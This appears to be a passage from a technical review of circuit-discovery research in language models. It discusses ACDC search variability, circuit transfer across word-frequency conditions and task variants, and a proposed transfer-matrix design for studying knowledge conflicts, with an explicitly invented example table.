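Redundancy can make a search's result partly arbitrary. Suppose heads X and Y each carry enough information for the model to answer "Uk". A search that removes components one at a time can remove either head, because the other makes up for the loss, but it must then keep the remaining one. Small differences between two people's prompts could decide which head it removes first, so the search might return X for one person and Y for the other, even though the model uses both heads for both people.

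Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the valid circuits in a network small enough to search completely. It has two hidden layers of three neurons each, and they trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They tested each possible circuit by deleting the rest of the network, and 85 gave the right answer every time. They then interpreted each circuit as a combination of logic gates, such as AND and OR, and found an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations per circuit. Preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation.

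The problem may be more or less severe in language models. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. When they trained a network on several logic functions at once, the number fell as they added functions, up to about four. A language model has far more neurons than these networks, but it also learns far more tasks.

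At least one result from a language model supports the same conclusion. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes two subgraphs for indirect object identification, the task of naming who receives an object. Both are perfectly accurate, but they overlap by only 4.1 percent.

### Seventy-five circuits for one copying task

Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits with different structures compute different things. In their main task, which is pure copying, each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model has to continue with the target. All the words in a prompt come from the same one of four bands, grouped by how often words occur in the model's training text. A control condition samples words by their natural frequency. The rule is the same in every condition, so the model has no obvious reason to need a different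 mechanism for each.

Makou and colleagues used ACDC, an automated search that tests a model's connections one at a time. It swaps the signal on a connection for the signal from a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the five repeated words. If the model's output barely changes, ACDC discards the connection. They ran the search three times per condition, with fresh prompts each time, on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and got 75 circuits.

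At first the circuits looked specialised. In the four larger models, circuits for rare words were bigger than circuits for common words. Circuits from the same frequency band also overlapped more than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for rarer words were 92.1 percent accurate on common words, while circuits for common words were only 71.7 percent accurate on rarer ones.

Repeating the search showed that little of the structural difference came from word frequency. The first two numeric columns of the table give the average Jaccard index between circuits, and the others give percent accuracy on the copying task. The core is the set of connections that appear in all five conditions.

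| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Full circuit | Core, selected connections only | Core, all outputs of its components |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 42 | 30 | 51 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 92 | 62 | 95 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 96 | 51 | 99 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 93 | 42 | 99 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 88 | 12 | 97 |

In Pythia-1.4B, two searches on the same frequency band find circuits with an overlap of only 0.39, compared with 0.37 for searches on different bands. Only 21 to 27 percent of the connections appear in all three searches on a band. Yet the circuits work about equally well on one another's prompts. Across the five models, a circuit's accuracy on prompts from another search was 99.0 to 101.7 percent of its accuracy on its own.

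The connections that appear in only one condition are especially unstable, since just 1 to 2 percent of them recur in all three searches. Makou and colleagues also ranked connections by a separate importance score. Most of the condition-specific connections ranked too low to be included in a circuit of the same size, so ACDC seems to have kept them by a narrow margin.

### What the circuits have in common

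The core alone performs poorly in the larger models, reaching only 12 percent accuracy in Pythia-1.4B. But when Makou and colleagues added the connections found in three or four of the five conditions, they closed at least 99 percent of the gap between the core and the full circuit in every model above 70 million parameters. Requiring a component to appear in every case can therefore hide a shared mechanism. Pham and colleagues may have had the same problem when they searched for heads that recur across conflicts, since the lowest threshold worked best.

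To measure transfer, Makou and colleagues started from the core, added further connections from one condition's circuit, and compared the gain in accuracy on that condition with the gain on the others:

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain on the other conditions}}{\text{gain on the circuit's own condition}}$$

A value of 1 means the added connections help every condition equally, and a value near 0 means they help only the circuit's own condition. Values ranged from 0.81 in Pythia-70M to 0.97 in Pythia-1.4B, where the gains were 75.6 points on the circuit's own condition and 73.3 points on the others.

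The reported gains probably come from adding all the connections outside the core, although the paper describes the added connections as those found in only one condition. The gains match the whole gap between the core and the full circuit in all five models, and the paper also reports that connections found in only one condition add almost nothing. If all the outside connections were added, the gains are good evidence that whole circuits transfer, but weaker evidence about the connections found in only one condition.

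Circuits still did slightly better on their own condition, by 1.6 to 2.9 points. Makou and colleagues attribute this advantage to the way they replaced signals, because it disappeared when they set signals to zero instead. But zeroing also reduced the three largest models to less than 1 percent accuracy, so an advantage could hardly have shown up in them. When signals were replaced with averages, the advantage in those models was about 5 to 7 points, though not statistically significant, so a small amount of real specialisation is still possible.

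A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement, in which the model chooses between "is" and "are", gave similar results. Transfer efficiency was between 0.94 and 0.99, and the connections that appeared in at least three of five conditions recovered nearly all of a circuit's accuracy.

### Testing components or connections

The last two columns of the table show how much the result depends on what researchers keep. Evaluation by connection keeps only the selected connections, while evaluation by component keeps everything a selected component sends out, including signals along connections that ACDC discarded. Switching from the first to the second raises the accuracy of Pythia-1.4B's core from 12 to 97 percent, which makes an incomplete circuit look almost perfect.

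Pham and colleagues replaced the entire outputs of attention heads, so their results can show whether two conflicts share components but not whether they also share the connections between those components.

### Exchanging activations between conditions

Copying activations from one run to another can test for shared processing without relying on a discovered circuit. Makou and colleagues ran a model on a prompt of rare words and another of common words, copied the residual stream at the last position from one run into the other, and checked whether the model then produced the target of the prompt the activations came from. At the best layer, it did so at least 94 percent of the time in every model with more than 70 million parameters. The success rate differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between swaps within a frequency band and swaps across bands.

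Makou and colleagues take this as causal evidence that the representations are interchangeable. It is weaker evidence that the model computes them in the same way. The exchange works best in late layers, such as layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M, where the residual stream may already contain the answer. Two separate circuits that wrote their answers in the same format would therefore pass this test too. In layers 0 to 2, the exchange never transferred the answer. For knowledge conflicts, the most useful layers to test would be those in between, where the model has begun to process the question but the logit lens does not yet show either answer.

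Word frequency did have one consistent effect. According to the logit lens, the models settled on rare words at 78 to 90 percent of their depth and on common words at 61 to 72 percent. Weakly stored facts could likewise emerge later than strongly stored ones, so answers that emerge at different depths may still come from the same circuit.

### A control in which copying and recall use different components

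The copying results would mean little if the tests could not detect separate mechanisms, so Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers, with four layers of four heads each, on a task with two rules. Every prompt has a start marker, a cue, six random tokens and a query that repeats one of the six. Suppose the six tokens are "k r d m t b" and the query is "d". With cue A, the model has to copy the token that followed "d", which is "m". With cue B, it has to give instead the partner of "d" in a fixed table it memorised during training. This resembles a context–memory conflict in which an instruction specifies which source to use.

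Seven of the ten models learned both rules with at least 99 percent accuracy. Before searching for circuits, the researchers checked whether the rules depended on different components by ablating either all the attention heads or all the MLP blocks in layers 1 to 3 (the first layer is layer 0). The table shows one model's accuracy, in percent.

| Ablated components | Copying from the prompt | Recalling from the table |
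|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Attention heads | 0 | 100 |
| MLP blocks | 99 | 20 |

Six of the seven models passed this check. In the seventh, recall also used attention, so the researchers excluded it. They then ran ACDC and the transfer tests on the other six.

Repeated searches on the same rule found circuits that overlapped by 0.79 on average and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different rules overlapped by 0.21, compared with 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. Transfer efficiency between the rules was −0.06, so the connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The copying circuits had 73 to 91 connections, while the recall circuits had 29 to 47.

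The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least in small models that the researchers selected for having them. Makou and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show the tests would detect natural competition between mechanisms in a pretrained model.

The control also cannot rule out a resolver, a shared component that reads the cue and selects the rule, even if copying and recall use separate circuits. ACDC compares each prompt with a corrupted version that has the same cue. A component that reads only the cue would give the same output in both runs, so ACDC would discard it. All six models could therefore have a resolver that does not appear in any of the circuits.

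### Families of circuits within one task

Other studies have found differences within a single task that seem to be more than noise. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt, using a method called ACC++. To explain why a head attends to a particular token, ACC++ splits the calculation into signals, each written by one earlier component along one direction, and looks for a small set without which the head would not attend there. It needs only one run of the model and no corrupted prompt.

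The circuits for indirect object identification fell into distinct clusters. The clusters depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 small and on smaller changes in wording in Pythia-160M. The same heads often received different signals in different clusters. When Franco and colleagues repeated the task in four languages, the circuits again shared components but often used different signals. Comparing which heads two circuits use is therefore not enough to tell whether they do the same work.

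Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, divided addition problems into 64 types by the number of digits in each operand. He ranked the connections in Gemma 2 2B by their importance for each type and grouped types with similar rankings. When he required a correlation of at least 0.6 between rankings, the types formed about five families, such as problems whose first number is longer and problems whose second number is longer. Gemma's accuracy sometimes differed by more than 20 percent when the two lengths were swapped, which suggests that the families matter. But the number of families depends on the cutoff, ranging from one at 0.4 to 64 close to 1.

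According to Makou and colleagues, neither study tested whether circuits that differed also functioned differently. Franco and colleagues did not try circuits from one cluster on prompts from another, so the circuits from some clusters might be interchangeable.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested whether a circuit found on one variant of a task transfers to other variants of it. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the complexity, syntax or subject matter of the prompts, and found a circuit for each variant in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A transfer counted as a failure if the circuit did worse on the new variant than the circuit found for that variant, by more than a margin for noise. The table counts pairs of variants across the three models.

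| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding which object is in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **43** | **86** | **7** |

The seven pairs in the last column are the best evidence for separate mechanisms within a task. The 86 one-way transfers are harder to interpret, because one mechanism might include the other or the two might partly overlap. Circuit size probably doesn't explain the asymmetry, since every circuit contained the top 5 percent of the model's connections. But the margin for noise came from resampling the test prompts, so it left out the variation between repeated searches, which Makou and colleagues found to be large.

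Overlap predicted transfer poorly. The median Jaccard index was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way, and 0.45 for pairs that did not transfer.

These results are consistent with the copying experiment. Completing a repeated sequence is the closest of the four tasks to copying, and all nine pairs transferred in both directions on that task. Makou and colleagues changed only the words, while Rai and colleagues also changed what the model had to do with them. For instance, Qwen's circuit recovered 93 percent of the model's preference for the right answer when the task was to give the first object in a list, but the same circuit recovered 27 percent when the task was to give the eighth.

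Asking about two people's universities in the same words is similar to the copying experiment, while asking about a university and an employer is more like testing two variants of a task. The comparison is imperfect because a model must also store different information about each person, which copying doesn't require.

### Circuits found on mixed examples

A search over many conflicts at once can produce a circuit that looks universal when it isn't. Rai and colleagues demonstrated this by combining addition with the box task. In Llama 3.1 8B, a circuit found on addition recovered 92 percent of the model's performance on addition but scored −17 percent on the box task, which is worse than no circuit. A circuit found on the box task recovered 60 percent on that task and 12 percent on addition. A circuit found on an equal mix of examples from both tasks recovered 92 percent on addition and 70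 percent on the box task.

The mixed circuit was largely a combination of the other two. Twenty-eight percent of its connections appeared in both separate circuits, 55 percent only in the box circuit, 15 percent only in the addition circuit and 2 percent in neither. If researchers pooled 1,000 knowledge conflicts and found one circuit that handled them all, it might also be a collection of smaller circuits. They should find a circuit for each fact, or at least for each relation, and then test whether it works on the others.

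Rai and colleagues also tried to find such groups automatically. Their method records which connections have high attribution scores for each example, then clusters examples with similar records. It separated different tasks completely. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, between 87 and 100 percent of examples were in a cluster dominated by one variant, compared with 50 percent for random groups. But when the researchers found a new circuit for each cluster, only four of the seven pairs showed a clear division of labour, and random groups also showed a division in two of the pairs. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping. Clustering could suggest which knowledge conflicts belong together, but researchers would still need to test those groupings.

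### A transfer matrix for knowledge conflicts

A transfer matrix shows how well the circuit found on each fact works on every other fact. For conflicts trained into a model, researchers could fill it using cross-model activation patching (CMAP) between a clean and a mixed model, as follows:

1. Find a circuit for each fact in the mixed model, using several wordings of the question.
2. Run the clean model on new wordings of fact *j* and save its activations.
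3. Run the mixed model on the same wordings, replacing the signals on the connections in fact *i*'s circuit with the saved ones.
4. Record the steering success rate (SSR), here over wordings of one question instead of over conflicts.

The test applies fact *i*'s list of connections to fact *j* but takes all activations from fact *j*'s own prompt, because activations from fact *i* could carry fact *i*'s answer.

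The table gives invented SSRs, in percent, for three possible models on three conflicts: Cavalli's university, a second person's university and a third person's employer. Each cell lists the results in that order. The first two conflicts have no university in common.

| Source of the circuit | One circuit | Families by relation | Separate circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cavalli's university | 90 / 82 / 78 | 90 / 72 / 14 | 90 / 15 / 13 |
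| Second person's university | 87 / 85 / 77 | 70 / 85 / 12 | 12 / 85 / 12 |
| Third person's employer | 86 / 81 / 80 | 11 / 13 / 80 | 11 / 13 / 80 |
| Random connections | 10 / 12 / 11 | 10 / 12 / 11 | 10 / 12 / 11 |

If the model uses one shared circuit, every entry is high. If it uses a different circuit for each relation, the two university circuits work on each other's facts but not on the employer fact. If it uses a separate circuit for each fact, only the diagonal entries, where each circuit is tested on its own fact, are high.

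Some facts are easier to flip than others, so it helps to compare each result with what the fact's own circuit and a random circuit achieve. If *S*ᵢⱼ is the SSR of fact *i*'s circuit on fact *j*, and *R*ⱼ is the rate for random connections, then

$$T_{ij} = \frac{S_{ij} - R_j}{S_{jj} - R_j}$$

A score of 1 means a borrowed circuit works as well as the fact's own, and 0 means it works no better than a random one. In the model with families by relation, Cavalli's circuit scores (72 − 12)/(85 − 12) = 0.82 on the second person's university, but only (14 − 11)/(80 − 11) = 0.04 on the employer.

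Three facts are enough to illustrate the patterns but not to establish them. Only one of them concerns an employer, so the matrix cannot show whether facts about employers form a family. The crossed design described earlier would also reveal any families of facts grouped by their answers. High values throughout the matrix could still come from shared extraction heads instead of a resolver.

### Controls for the matrix

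The most important control is to search for each fact's circuit several times with different wordings and test every version on the same held-out wordings. As with overlap, a difference between two facts' circuits means little unless it exceeds the difference between versions of one fact's circuit. Makou and colleagues recommend at least five searches per condition for models with a billion parameters or more. Their 75 circuits took about 736 GPU-hours, or roughly 10 hours each. At that rate, five searches on each of 30 facts would take about 1,500 GPU-hours, so researchers would have to test only a sample of the 1,000 conflicts in SynWikiBio.

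The random circuits should be the same size as the real ones. Makou and colleagues compared each circuit with 100 random sets of the same number of connections, drawn from the whole model. This is a lenient comparison, because random connections rarely form a working path. Drawing the sets from the same layers as the real circuit would make it stricter. The circuits for different facts should also be the same size as each other, because a larger circuit may transfer well simply by including more of the model.

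Held-out prompts guard against circuits that depend on one phrasing, but the number of prompts limits the precision of each entry. With 20 new wordings per fact, one flip changes the SSR by 5 points, so a difference between 85 and 90 percent would not be meaningful.

Researchers could test whether each circuit is specific to conflicts by ablating it and measuring recall for people who have only one biography. SSR does not apply to these people, because there is no second answer to steer towards. If Cavalli's circuit is equally important for recalling their universities, it is probably a circuit for recalling universities. Researchers should ablate individual connections where possible, because Li and Subramani found circuits of whole components to be unspecific.

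Researchers also need a case in which transfer should fail. The task with two rules is one for small models. In a larger model, they could compare recalling a fact with copying a random word from the prompt. If the circuits for these two tasks also appeared to transfer, high transfer values between knowledge conflicts would not be evidence that their circuits do the same work.

### Parts of the matrix that exist

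Published experiments fill in part of such a matrix, though they test whole heads instead of connections. For conflicts between prompt and memory, Jin and colleagues and Li and colleagues took heads found using capitals and tested them on other relations, which gives one row. The heads transferred well to some relations and poorly to others, which looks more like families of relations sharing a circuit than like one circuit for all relations or a separate circuit for each. But without circuits found on those other relations, we can't tell whether transfer works in both directions.

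There is much less work on conflicts between two stored facts, and Pham and colleagues knew of only two notable earlier studies. Their experiments with 30 heads chosen for each conflict correspond to the diagonal, where each set of heads is tested on its own conflict. Their test of recurring heads adds a row for a single shared set. In Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-4B, the results in that row fall between those expected from one circuit and from separate circuits. The off-diagonal entries, which measure whether the heads chosen for one person steer the answer about another, would show which conflicts share a mechanism. Pham and colleagues already have the trained models and lists of heads needed to measure these entries.
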